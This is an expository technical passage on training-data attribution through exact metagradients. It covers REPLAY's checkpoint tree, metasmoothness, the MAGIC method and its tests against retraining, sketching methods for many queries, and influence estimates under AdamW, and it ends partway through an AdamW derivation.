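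For attribution, the choice is the weight of each example. Weight wᵢ multiplies the loss of example i throughout training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes the example. If f(w) is the query's loss after training with weights w, then

removal effect ≈ −∂f/∂wᵢ

Hara and colleagues' backward pass computes this derivative for plain SGD, but it needs the parameters saved from every step. In 2025, a team that included Ilyas and Engstrom introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that works for other optimizers and needs far fewer saved states. Its main ideas come from older research on tuning hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure.

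### Running SGD in reverse

In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) tried to avoid saving the parameters at every step by running training backward from the final model.

Plain SGD is hard to reverse, because each update uses the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are exactly what the reversal is trying to find. Momentum gets around this problem. SGD with momentum keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves the parameters by that average:

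mₖ₊₁ = γmₖ + (1 − γ)gₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηmₖ₊₁

Anyone who has the final θ and m can recover the previous parameters by adding ηm back. The gradient gₖ at those parameters then gives the previous average:

mₖ = (mₖ₊₁ − (1 − γ)gₖ)/γ

With perfect arithmetic, repeating these two steps leads back to the start of training. On a real computer this fails because each division by γ enlarges the rounding error in m. At γ = 0.9, an error of 10⁻⁷ grows to about 0.004 after 100 reversed steps and to about 140 after 200, even if nothing else amplifies it.

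Maclaurin and colleagues point out that some loss of information is unavoidable, since training is supposed to bring many different starting points to similar solutions. They store only the information that each multiplication by γ discards. They represent m with whole numbers and a γ of 0.9 as the fraction 9/10. To multiply 47 by 0.9, the program divides by 10, which gives 4 with remainder 7, and multiplies the 4 by 9 to get 36. Because 36 is a multiple of 9, the program can add any digit from 0 to 8 and still recover the 36, so it adds the 7 and stores 43. To reverse the step, it divides 43 by 9, which gives 4 with remainder 7, and recombines them into 47. A remainder of 9 is too large to add this way, so the program stores part of it in a separate buffer.

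On average, the buffer grows by 0.15 bits per parameter per step, about 200 times less than if it stored a 32-bit number. At γ = 0.98, it grows about 1,000 times less.

With these gradients, the researchers tuned 800 separate learning rates for a 100-step run on MNIST. They also started with ten blank images and adjusted the pixels to make a training set for recognizing digits. They noted that the same method could compute the gradient with respect to the weighting of the training data. But their algorithm was specific to SGD with momentum, and they suggested but did not show that it would extend to Adam.

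### Forward and reverse modes

Two years later, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave a more general formulation that doesn't require reversible updates. They describe training as a sequence of states. A state s contains everything the optimizer carries from one step to the next, so for Adam it is (θ, m, v). Each step is a function of the previous state and of the choices w:

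sₖ₊₁ = hₖ(sₖ, w)

Let Aₖ be the derivative of the new state at step k with respect to the old state, and let Bₖ be the derivative of the new state with respect to w. By the chain rule, the metagradient is a sum over steps. The term for step k multiplies Bₖ, the immediate effect of w at that step, by the A matrices of all later steps and by the query's gradient at the final state.

There are two ways to compute this sum. Forward mode runs alongside training and keeps track of Z, the derivative of the current state with respect to w:

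Zₖ₊₁ = AₖZₖ + Bₖ

It can discard each state after using it, but Z has one column per choice, so the computation grows with the number of choices. A learning rate and a momentum constant need only two columns, but a separate weight for every training example needs one column per example, which is as impractical as carrying a separate gap forward for each one.

Reverse mode starts from the query and multiplies in the other order, as Hara and colleagues' algorithm does. It carries a single vector the size of the state, so its computation doesn't grow with the number of choices. However, storing all the states makes its memory use grow with the number of steps.

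Attribution usually involves many training examples and few queries, which favors reverse mode. Forward mode is still useful because one pass computes how one reweighting of the data would affect every query. For this reason, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) follows each backward pass with a forward one. It also uses the fact that a backward pass can start from any weighted sum of query gradients, although the pass then gives scores only for that sum.

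### The backward pass under momentum and Adam

As Ilyas and Engstrom describe it, REPLAY's backward pass has the same structure as Hara and colleagues' algorithm, but the vector it carries, Δ, is the gradient of the query with respect to the whole state, not just θ. At each step, the pass computes the derivative of the next state with respect to an example's weight and adds the inner product of that derivative and Δ to the example's score. It then multiplies Δ by the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one.

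With plain SGD, the state is just θ, so the scores are the same apart from the sign.

They differ with momentum. For example, a one-parameter model starts with θ = 0 and m = 0 and trains on 2 and then 6, with the loss ½(θ − z)², η = 1 and γ = 0.5. It ends at θ = 4, or at 3 if the run skips the 2. Working backward, the derivative of the final θ is 0.5 with respect to θ after the first step and −0.5 with respect to m after that step. Raising the weight of the 2 changes that θ at a rate of +1 and that m at a rate of −1, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the difference between the two runs. Half of the example's effect passes through the running average m, so a method that tracked only θ would miss that half.

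Adam adds a third component, v, through which an example affects the size of later steps. The algorithm needs no separate derivation for this, because automatic differentiation handles any differentiable update.

Each update contains a gradient, so the software has to differentiate a gradient. Standard tools don't always support this for models spread over several GPUs. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, the documentation of an open implementation, describes a patch to PyTorch that makes the necessary communication between GPUs twice differentiable.

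### Why storing the run takes too much memory

In principle, a developer could apply standard automatic differentiation to the entire training program. This method stores the intermediate results of a computation so that it can work backward through them. For a single update of a large language model, these stored results may already fill much of a GPU's memory, and a run of 1,024 updates would need roughly 1,024 times as much.

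Saving only the states takes far less space, because the software can rebuild any step's intermediate results from that step's state and batch. But Adam's m and v triple the size of each state, to 12 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. A run of 1,024 steps would need about 12 terabytes, and one of 100,000 steps about 1.2 petabytes. Bergson saves a checkpoint at every step, which is manageable for short fine-tuning runs.

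The remaining option is checkpointing, which saves some of the states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the training run. The repeated parts must use the same batches and random numbers, or the algorithm would differentiate through the wrong run. Maclaurin and colleagues rejected checkpointing because they expected it to take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. REPLAY makes it practical with a schedule for which states to keep and when to delete them.

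### Recomputing states from a tree

REPLAY arranges the saved states in a tree. The tree's branching factor is the number of parts into which REPLAY divides each stretch of training.

After an ordinary training run of 1,024 steps, the algorithm with a branching factor of 32 runs training again and saves 32 evenly spaced states, one at the start of each 32-step stretch. It then reruns the last stretch, saving every state, passes backward through it and deletes those states. It does the same for each earlier stretch, in reverse order. These reruns add up to one more full run, so the total is three runs' worth of training steps. The algorithm never holds more than 32 + 32 = 64 states at once. Saving the 32 evenly spaced states during the original training would reduce the total to two runs.

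With a branching factor of 2, the algorithm saves the start and midpoint of the run, then divides the second half the same way until it reaches single steps. This takes ten levels, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At two states per level, it saves at most 20 states. The actual number is lower because the start of a stretch is often a state that the level above has already saved. Each level repeats at most one full run's worth of steps, so the total, including the original run, is at most 11 runs' worth.

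In general, a run of T steps with branching factor k has log_k T levels. It needs at most k × log_k T stored states and 1 + log_k T runs' worth of training steps. The table compares this with simpler schemes for 1,024 steps:

| Scheme | Stored states | Training steps, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1,024 | 1 |
| Save only the first state and restart from it for each step | 1 | 512.5 |
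| Save every 32nd state and restart from the nearest for each step | 32 | 16.5 |
| REPLAY, branching factor 2 | 20 | 11 |
| REPLAY, branching factor 4 | 20 | 6 |
| REPLAY, branching factor 32 | 64 | 3 |

A factor of 4 is clearly better than a factor of 2 here, because it needs no more storage and only slightly more than half the training steps. For the billion-parameter model under Adam, 20 states take up 240 gigabytes and 64 states take up 768 gigabytes. Disks can hold either amount, but 12 terabytes would be a serious burden for such a short run.

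The scheme of saving a few states and rebuilding the others also applies beyond image and language models. *GUILD* (2026) uses it in imitation learning, where a model learns to act from demonstrations, to work out which demonstrations affect the model's performance.

The counts in the table cover only the repeated training steps, not the backward computation. A backward step takes longer than an ordinary update because it involves second derivatives. Ilyas and Engstrom measured the total computation at 3 to 5 times that of training the model, or 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU for one query on CIFAR-10. Eleven runs of recomputation alone would exceed that range, so their experiments presumably used a larger branching factor or kept more states.

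As with SGD-influence, each additional query needs another backward pass. Long runs can also cause a numerical problem because Δ passes through every step without rescaling. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that Δ overflows over a full run.

### An exact gradient is not an exact prediction

REPLAY's gradient is exact apart from rounding, but using it to predict the effect of removing training data still requires extrapolating from an infinitesimal change in the data's weight, as with SOURCE.

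The earlier two-number model, trained with plain SGD on 2, 6, 2 and 6, shows the difference. If w is the weight of the 2 in both epochs, the final parameter is

θ = 4.5 − 0.125w²

At w = 1, the derivative is −0.25, so the metagradient predicts a shift of +0.25, twice the true shift. Adding up the separate occurrences gave the same overestimate. Shi and colleagues' correction removes this error, but REPLAY doesn't, because the derivative is already correct and the error comes from approximating a curve with a straight line.

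Here the prediction still has the right sign. In a real network, f(w) can be so jagged that its slope at w = 1 is almost useless for predicting f(0). Many standard training procedures have this problem.

Large learning rates are one cause. If the curvature h is high enough that ηh is 2.3, the factor 1 − ηh is −1.3, and 50 SGD steps multiply an existing gap by about 500,000. In a network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the run itself can stay bounded while its derivative becomes enormous. But if the query's loss always stays between 0 and 5, a slope of 500,000 can hold only while the example's weight changes by less than 0.00001, so the slope can't be used to predict the effect of removing the example.

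Maclaurin and colleagues saw this in a network with two hidden layers trained for only 50 steps. At high learning rates, the gradient of the final loss with respect to the learning rate no longer indicated the broader shape of the curve. They worked around the problem by starting with small learning rates and stopping when the metagradient began to grow.

Adam causes trouble even at small learning rates. At its first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and v̂ equals g², so the update for each parameter is

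η · g / (|g| + ε)

This update is close to η times the sign of g. If the gradients of two examples nearly cancel for some parameter, a slight change in one example's weight can reverse that parameter's whole step. The slope of the update at g = 0 is η/ε, or 100 million times the learning rate at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

A single parameter can make the metagradient computed by automatic differentiation infinite or undefined, not just large. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite at v = 0. A parameter has v = 0 if its gradient has so far been exactly zero, as when it belongs to a word that hasn't yet appeared in training.

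### Measuring smoothness with three training runs

REPLAY's developers call a training procedure metasmooth if a small change in the choice changes its metagradient only slightly. They also proposed measuring this with three ordinary training runs that share a seed and batch order, without computing any metagradients.

The experimenter picks a direction d in which to change the choice, for example a random change to the pixels of some training images, and a step size t. The three runs use the choices w, w + td and w + 2td. Subtracting each run's final parameters from those of the next run gives two sets of changes. If training is smooth, the two equal changes to the data should move most parameters in the same direction both times.

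Each parameter counts as +1 if its two changes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the size of the first change so that parameters that hardly moved have little effect. For example, suppose three parameters change by +0.6, −0.3 and +0.1 between the first two runs, and by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.2 between the next two. The signs match for the first two parameters but not for the third, so the score is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

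The score is quick to compute and works for any architecture, so it is practical for comparing many training recipes. It is also rather coarse, because it uses only the signs of the second set of changes and would be the same if they were all a hundred times larger. It depends on the direction and the step size, and it concerns the parameters rather than a particular query. A high score therefore makes useful metagradients more likely, but only retraining on altered data can test whether the predictions are accurate.

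### Changes that make training smoother

The same team measured many variants of the network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Three changes consistently raised the score:

- making the layers wider
- placing batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, before the activation functions instead of after them
- scaling down the network's outputs

The last change helps because halving the outputs halves their sensitivity to the parameters, which cuts the Gauss–Newton curvature to a quarter where the predictions are similar. The factors 1 − ηh then stay closer to 1, so small differences between runs grow less.

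All three changes lower accuracy slightly, though later experiments show only roughly how much. The ResNet-9 models for which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues computed exact metagradients averaged 89.88 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set. Ilyas and Engstrom cite a speed-optimized recipe, known for reaching 94 percent, as the source of their own ResNet-9. The recipes may differ in ways unrelated to smoothness, so the four-point gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost by making training smoother.

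For Adam, the remedy is a second small constant, ε_root, inside the square root. At the first step, the update becomes

η · g / (√(g² + ε_root) + ε)

With ε_root = 10⁻⁸, the slope at zero falls from 100 million times the learning rate to about 10,000 times, and the derivative of the square root is finite even for parameters that have never had a gradient. But parameters with gradients well below 10⁻⁴ take smaller steps than under ordinary Adam. A larger ε_root makes training smoother but less like Adam.

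Ilyas and Engstrom also describe a simpler workaround for models trained from scratch. They train for a few hundred steps, treat the result as a fixed starting point and compute the metagradient only for the rest of the run. In their experience, this was enough to make training smooth. But it gives no scores for occurrences in those first steps, when influence per unit of learning rate was unusually high as measured with data value embeddings.

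### Whether the scores describe the original model

The developer has to change the training procedure to make it metasmooth, for instance by widening the model or modifying Adam. The exact scores are therefore for the changed model, and a training example might affect the original model differently.

Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. But they argue that without smoothness, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the results of retraining well, and almost all known attribution methods do this. Switching to a smooth procedure therefore doesn't lose a more accurate analysis of the original run, because no such analysis is available. They add that smooth variants often exist, and that researchers have found them for language models, image classifiers and CLIP, which matches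 images with text.

This is a good reason not to expect accurate predictions from a jagged run, but it doesn't show that scores from the smooth variant apply to the original. The reply also concerns a single run with a fixed seed. Averaging over many seeds can produce a smooth curve even if every run is jagged, so a method such as SOURCE, which estimates average behavior, may still be useful for an unmodified procedure.

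The objection matters less to a developer than to an auditor. A developer can train the deployed model with the smooth recipe and get scores for that model, losing only some accuracy. An auditor who has to explain an existing model gets scores for a substitute, and would need evidence that deleting the same data changes both models in similar ways. Similar overall accuracy is not enough to establish that.

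Fine-tuning is the most favorable case because it already starts from a pretrained model, which the workaround of a few hundred steps approximates. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues attributed only the fine-tuning stage of a language model with 92 million parameters, keeping the pretrained starting point fixed. The objection is more serious for pretraining, where making the run smooth means either changing the recipe or leaving the earliest data out of the analysis.

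## Exact influence for one trained model: MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom used REPLAY to build an attribution method called MAGIC (metagradient-based attribution via ground-truth influence computation). MAGIC's predictions almost perfectly matched the results of retraining without a small random part of the training data. But the predictions apply to one trained model rather than to the training procedure in general, and each query needs its own replay.

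### One model instead of an average

Training a network again on the same data with a different seed changes its loss on a query, and nothing in the dataset explains that change. Let f(w) be the query's loss after training with example weights w, and let f̂(w) be a prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction has two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

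The first part is the reducible error, which is zero if the prediction equals the average loss over seeds. The second part, the irreducible error, is the variance between seeds and is the same for every attribution method. Suppose that models retrained without certain examples have an average loss of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A prediction of 0.60 then has an expected squared error of 0.0004 + 0.0025 = 0.0029. Predicting the average exactly would only lower it to 0.0025.

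Single-model attribution removes the second part by fixing the initial parameters, the batch order and every other random choice. Each w then produces exactly one loss, so an example's effect on this particular model has an exact value. SGD-influence already targeted this effect, but Ilyas and Engstrom made the target explicit and ran tests on much larger models.

*MAGIC* argues that predicting the loss of one trained model is harder than the usual problem of predicting the average loss over seeds, because solving the first problem would also solve the second. Averaging perfect predictions for each seed would give the average loss, but a method that perfectly predicts the average can still be wrong about every individual model. Perfect predictions for each seed would also give the whole range of outcomes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* studies that range and points out that an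 example can drastically change the distribution of a model's outputs without changing their mean.

The argument is weaker for imperfect predictions. Averaging over seeds shrinks errors that vary randomly from run to run, but it does not shrink an error with the same sign in every run, such as a consistent overestimate from approximating a curve with a straight line. Averaging also takes one training run and one replay per seed for each query.

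An example can have different scores under the two targets. *f-INE* (2025) found that the sets of influential examples identified by influence functions, TRAK and TracIn are inconsistent when only the seed or the data order changes. This variation is noise for someone interested in average behavior, but part of it may be real for someone interested in one model, because an example can matter more in one run than in another.

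### From a gradient to a prediction

The metagradient with respect to the example weights is the influence function, computed by differentiating through the actual training run instead of using the classical formula for a converged model.

To turn the derivative into a prediction, MAGIC treats the loss as a linear function of the weights near ordinary training, where every weight is 1:

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

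To predict how removing a set of examples changes f, MAGIC adds up the estimated effect of removing each one, −∂f/∂wᵢ.

One replay gives a prediction for every possible subset. To predict the effect of removing 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the user adds up their scores. The sum is already in units of loss, so it needs no rescaling.

### Three tests against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings:

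| Setting | Training | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 from scratch, 12 epochs | 50,000 images | 50 test images |
| WikiText | GPT-2 (125 million parameters), fine-tuned for 4 epochs | 4,608 passages of 512 tokens | 50 test passages |
| Instruction tuning | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 270,000 instructions with answers | 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |

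All three use the smoother training recipes that REPLAY needs. The image network, for example, is 2.5 times its usual width.

For each setting, the researchers removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same seed and batch order, and computed the linear datamodeling score. With 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

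*Bergson* (2026) describes a separate implementation and a partial replication. Its developers repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 50 queries and 400 retrained models, and their scores for both MAGIC and influence functions with EK-FAC were comparable to the published ones. They had to choose the batch size, and they set Adam's smoothing constant, ε_root, to 10⁻⁶, where Ilyas and Engstrom had used 10⁻⁸. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact set of hyperparameters, although the larger constant also makes training smoother.

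### Removing more of the data

The scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20 percent of it. They attribute the decline to curvature in how the loss depends on the data weights. In the earlier two-number model, whose final parameter is 4.5 − 0.125w², the linear prediction for removing the 2 was twice the true shift. But when the weight of the 2 drops only from 1 to 0.9, the parameter shifts by 0.02375, and the linear prediction of 0.025 is about 5 percent too high.

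Chen, Golubovic and colleagues report exact scores for this decline on two tasks. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, MAGIC scored above 0.99 in both cases. The fine-tuning took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the model's response to the data probably stayed close to linear.

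Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors because its predictions are nearly perfect when little data is removed. This is true close to the full dataset, where the metagradient gives the best linear approximation. When 20 percent of the data is removed, a linear predictor fitted to models retrained without that much data could be more accurate.

Predicting the effect of random removals is also easier than many practical tasks. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) points out that adding up individual effects may work well for random deletions but badly for a group of closely related examples. If a dataset contains ten near-copies of a passage, removing any one may change very little because the model learns the same thing from the other nine. The sum of the ten small effects could greatly underestimate the effect of removing all ten. A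 random 1 percent of the data would rarely include all ten copies, so the standard test would hardly detect this error.

### Whether the comparison is fair

TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions were at a disadvantage in these tests, because researchers typically use them to predict average behavior. Vary and colleagues, for example, averaged EK-FAC scores over as many as 30 training runs. Even a perfect predictor of the average would score lower on a single model, because it doesn't capture how that model's response to a deletion differs from the average.

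The size of this disadvantage depends on the task. The noise estimates of Vary and colleagues imply that a perfect predictor of average behavior would correlate at only about 0.48 with the results of retraining once per subset on their CIFAR-10 task, but at about 0.85 on their GPT-2 task. These aren't exact limits for the MAGIC tests, because fixing the seed removes any noise that all the subsets share, but they suggest that the different target could explain much of the gap on CIFAR-10. The different target is less likely to explain the chance-level results on Gemma-2B, because fine-tuning starts from a shared pretrained model, which limits the effect of the seed.

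The settings of the earlier methods matter too. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a comparison of attribution software, reports scores of 0.833 for MAGIC and 0.664 for EK-FAC influence functions on the only model small enough to run MAGIC on. It set EK-FAC's damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. The model and test differ from Ilyas and Engstrom's, but the small gap shows that influence functions don't always do as badly as they did on Gemma-2B.

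The fairest comparison of average behavior would be between MAGIC's scores averaged over several seeds and the average of many retrained models. Ilyas and Engstrom explain how to do this averaging but don't test it.

### One replay per query

For each query, MAGIC needs a replay that takes three to five times the computation of training. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their work once, computing gradients for all the training examples and, for EK-FAC, estimating the curvature, so additional queries take little extra time. Ilyas and Engstrom found both methods 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 image. Since MAGIC's time grows in proportion to the number of queries, it would lose this advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. At 15 minutes each, 500 queries would take MAGIC 125 hours on one GPU.

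MAGIC loses its speed advantage at far fewer queries when EK-FAC runs on faster software. In the *dattri-LLM* comparison, MAGIC took 74 times as long as the fastest full version of EK-FAC to score 64 queries. EK-FAC therefore scored all 64 in slightly less time than MAGIC took for one. MAGIC also needed too much GPU memory to run on larger models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Retraining is the better choice when the examples to remove are already known, because one retraining run takes less computation than a replay and gives the exact answer for every query at once. MAGIC is more useful for finding which of many thousands of examples matter, or for comparing many possible deletions.

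The workaround of leaving the first few hundred steps unscored would exclude a large part of the CIFAR-10 run, which has only 600 steps. If training runs for several epochs, each example still gets a score for its later occurrences, but in a one-epoch run the examples used in those steps would get no score.

### Measuring many queries at once

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by using each one for a weighted combination of queries. For example, explaining only the average loss over 500 test images takes a single replay.

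Getting separate scores for each query is harder. Chen and colleagues arrange the scores in a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example, then estimate the matrix from a limited number of replays:

1. Choose how much weight to give each query, and combine their gradients accordingly.
2. Run a replay from the combined gradient. The result, u, is a weighted sum of the rows.
3. Run training in forward mode to compute how the final parameters would respond if the example weights changed in proportion to u.
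4. Take the inner product of that response with each query's gradient. This shows how closely the query's row aligns with u.
5. Add to each estimated row its component along the part of u that earlier replays haven't covered, and start again with a new combination.

The forward pass is needed because u alone doesn't show how much each query contributed to it. One pass is enough for all the queries, as Gunn had observed.

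Suppose two queries have the scores (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) for three training examples. A replay of their sum returns (2, 2, 2). The forward pass gives an inner product of 6 for each query, so both get the estimate (1, 1, 1), which is only the part their scores share. A second replay, of the first query minus the second, returns (2, 0, −2). With both replays, the forward pass recovers both rows of scores exactly. This saves no replays with two queries, but if hundreds of queries depend on similar data, a smaller number of replays can capture much of the matrix.

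The best combinations depend on the goal. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error of the matrix, so it uses the leading principal components of the query gradients, which are the combinations that account for the most variation among them. These components give more weight to queries with large gradients, which also tend to have large scores and so contribute most to the squared error.

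SPELL is designed for the linear datamodeling score, which counts every query equally, whatever the size of its scores. It follows MAGE for the first ten replays or the first tenth of the budget, whichever is larger, to get a rough estimate of the size of each query's scores. It then uses these estimates to scale the queries to similar sizes before choosing further combinations. A lower limit on the estimates prevents a query whose size is badly underestimated from dominating the next replay.

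The table shows the results for 500 queries after removing 1 percent of the training data. The reconstruction error is the size of the error in the matrix divided by the size of the exact matrix.

| Method | Replays | Reconstruction error, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
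| 50 individual queries | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Principal components, no forward pass | 50 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Exact MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

MAGE and the method without a forward pass use the same combinations, so the difference between them shows the benefit of the forward pass. SPELL has the best datamodeling scores of the methods with 50 replays, but with a tenth of exact MAGIC's replays, it gets only a little over a third of exact MAGIC's score. A better choice of combinations wouldn't help much. When Chen and colleagues chose the 50 combinations using the exact matrix, which a real user wouldn't have, the CIFAR-10 score rose only to 0.39. Doubling the replays to 100 raised SPELL's score to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on TinyStories.

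SPELL still requires a lot of computation. Fifty replays take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, and each replay also needs a forward pass through training. Its score of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 is only modestly higher than the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom found for earlier methods, although the training recipes differ.

MAGE's low reconstruction error can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the scores of different queries vary by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter of queries with the largest scores accounts for 99.2 percent of the matrix's squared size. With 500 replays for 1,000 queries, MAGE's reconstruction error was below 0.5 percent, but its average error per query was 45 percent. Its datamodeling score was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the largest scores and 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. Exact MAGIC scored 0.88 on the quarter with the smallest scores,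 so these queries are predictable, but MAGE's replays capture little of their scores.

A developer can check for this problem before running any replays, because the size of a query's gradient predicts the size of its scores, with a rank correlation above 0.99 on both tasks. If the gradients vary widely in size, MAGE is suited to finding the data behind the largest effects, and SPELL is suited to making predictions for every query.

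### Preparing for queries that come later

Chen and colleagues choose their combinations using the query gradients, so they need to know the queries before they start. Gunn's method does the heavy computation during training, before anyone has chosen a query or the examples to delete. Gunn gives the example of an artist who wants to know whether a model's output depends on their work. A stored summary of the training run could provide an estimate without retraining.

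The method chooses a random direction in which to change the weights of all the training examples at once, then uses forward mode to compute how the final parameters respond. It repeats this for many directions and stores the responses. For each query, it uses the gradient of the query's loss to convert each response into a change in that loss. It multiplies each change by the total weight that the direction gives to the deleted examples, averages over all directions and rescales the result. The effects of the other examples average out because their random weights are unrelated to those of the deleted ones.

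This first-order version estimates the same linear prediction as MAGIC. Gunn also stores second- and higher-order responses, which can account for how examples interact. In the two-number model, the first-order estimate for removing the 2 is a shift of +0.25. The second-order term is −0.125, which brings the total to the correct +0.125. The algorithm computes the higher-order responses by running training on short polynomials instead of ordinary numbers. The random directions have to be complex numbers, because real ones would bias the estimates.

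Gunn proves that using more directions can make the error as small as desired if the learning algorithm and the query are "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, measured across all the training examples together. MAGIC has no comparable guarantee, because more computation doesn't reduce the error of a straight-line approximation. But with the constants in Gunn's proof, limiting the error to a tenth of the stability bound, with a 5 percent chance of failure, requires about 61,000 directions, and each takes at least as much computation as a training run.

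Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names, with two changes that make training smoother. The higher-order terms shrank as the theory requires. Gunn then used 500 directions to predict how deleting the 18 names that contain an "x" would change the loss on the name "max". Including second- and third-order terms made the prediction more accurate than the linear one. Gunn calls the experiments "extremely minimal" and did not test how stability changes with larger models or datasets.

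Storage would be a problem for larger models. Five hundred directions with three orders each require 1,500 vectors the size of the model, which would take up at least 6 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

The random directions also add noise that can hide the effect of a single example. If all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 had effects of similar size, the noise from 500 directions would be several times larger than the effect of any one image. The method therefore suits large groups of related examples better, such as an artist's complete works. If their effects have the same sign, the total effect grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the noise in the first-order estimate grows only with the square root of that size.

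## Measuring the errors of trajectory methods under AdamW

MAGIC needs a separate pass through training for every query, so a developer with many queries has good reason to prefer an approximation such as data value embedding. But data value embedding assumes plain SGD, and developers train most language models with AdamW. In May 2026, Deng and colleagues, including data value embedding's lead author, measured the error this mismatch causes, then extended the method to AdamW and studied the error that remained.

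### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues use the effect of skipping a single occurrence of an example as the ground truth. They divide the gap between an attribution score and this effect into three parts.

Config-level error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. The batches and learning-rate schedule are easy to match because the software can read them from the training log, but a different optimizer requires a new derivation.

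Algorithm-level error comes from the approximations that make the calculation feasible, mainly the first-order approximation, which treats the final parameters as a linear function of the example's weight. System-level error comes from rounding and from GPU operations whose results vary between runs. Retraining also has system-level error, so no attribution method can remove it, but it was small in these experiments.

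### Why formulas for SGD fail under AdamW

Under SGD, an example's gradient enters the parameter update only at the step that uses it, whereas under AdamW it also enters the running averages m and v. With β₁ = 0.9, a tenth of the batch gradient goes into m at that step and continues to affect the updates for many steps afterwards. The average v contains the square of the batch gradient, so the example's effect on v depends on the other examples in the batch. The update divides by √v̂, so it isn't linear in the example's gradient.

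A small calculation shows both problems. Suppose a model has one parameter, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and no weight decay. The first batch has two examples with gradients 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. Skipping the second example lowers the batch gradient to 0.15. The next batch has a gradient of −0.2 in both runs. The table gives the gap between the runs in units of the learning rate η:

| | Gap after step 1 | Gap after step 2 |
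|---|---|---|
| True effect of skipping the example | 0 | 0.140 |
| Formula for SGD | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Derivative through Adam's update | 0 | 0.125 |

Adam's first step has length η regardless of the gradient's size, so both runs move equally far. The example's effect is stored in m and v and reaches the parameter only at the second step. If all the gradients were a hundred times smaller, the SGD prediction would be too, but the true gap wouldn't change, because Adam divides out their overall scale. The difference between 0.125 and 0.140 is algorithm-level error.

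Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, measured the delay between a change to AdamW's state and its effect on the loss, using artificial problems with quadratic losses. They changed the parameters, the first-moment estimate m and the second-moment estimate v one at a time. The effect on the loss peaked about 6 steps after a change to the parameters, 16 after a change to m and 26 after a change to v. In two image classifiers, raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.99 made the accumulated effect 12 to 14 times larger.

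*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated each example's Shapley value, its average contribution over many possible training subsets, by retraining the same model with SGD and with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of the disagreement could be noise from the random choice of subsets, but the result suggests that an example's value depends on the optimizer. For predicting an example's effect within a single Adam step, a formula that included Adam's averages had a correlation above 0.99 with the true effect. For the SGD version, the paper reports 0.74 in one place and 0.11 in another. Predicting effects within one step is much easier because there are no later steps to follow.

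### Following the parameters and both averages

For SGD, leaving an example out of a batch is equivalent to shifting the parameters by a fixed amount. This isn't true for AdamW, since a shift in the parameters leaves m and v as they were. Deng and colleagues therefore designed AdamW-influence to change the batch gradient instead. If z is in the batch at step s, the altered gradient is

gₛ(α) = gₛ − (α/B) ∇L(z, θₛ)

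At α = 0 this is the original run, and at α = 1 the run skips z. The method computes how fast each part of the optimizer's state changes as α rises from 0. At step s, the changes in the two averages are

δm = −(1 − β₁) · ∇L(z, θₛ)/B

δv = −2(1 − β₂) · gₛ · ∇L(z, θₛ)/B

with the multiplication done separately for each parameter. These changes then move the parameters by δθ. At the next step, the model computes its gradient at slightly different parameters, which changes the gradient by Hδθ. The averages keep part of their old deviation and add this new one:

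δm ← β₁δm + (1 − β₁)Hδθ

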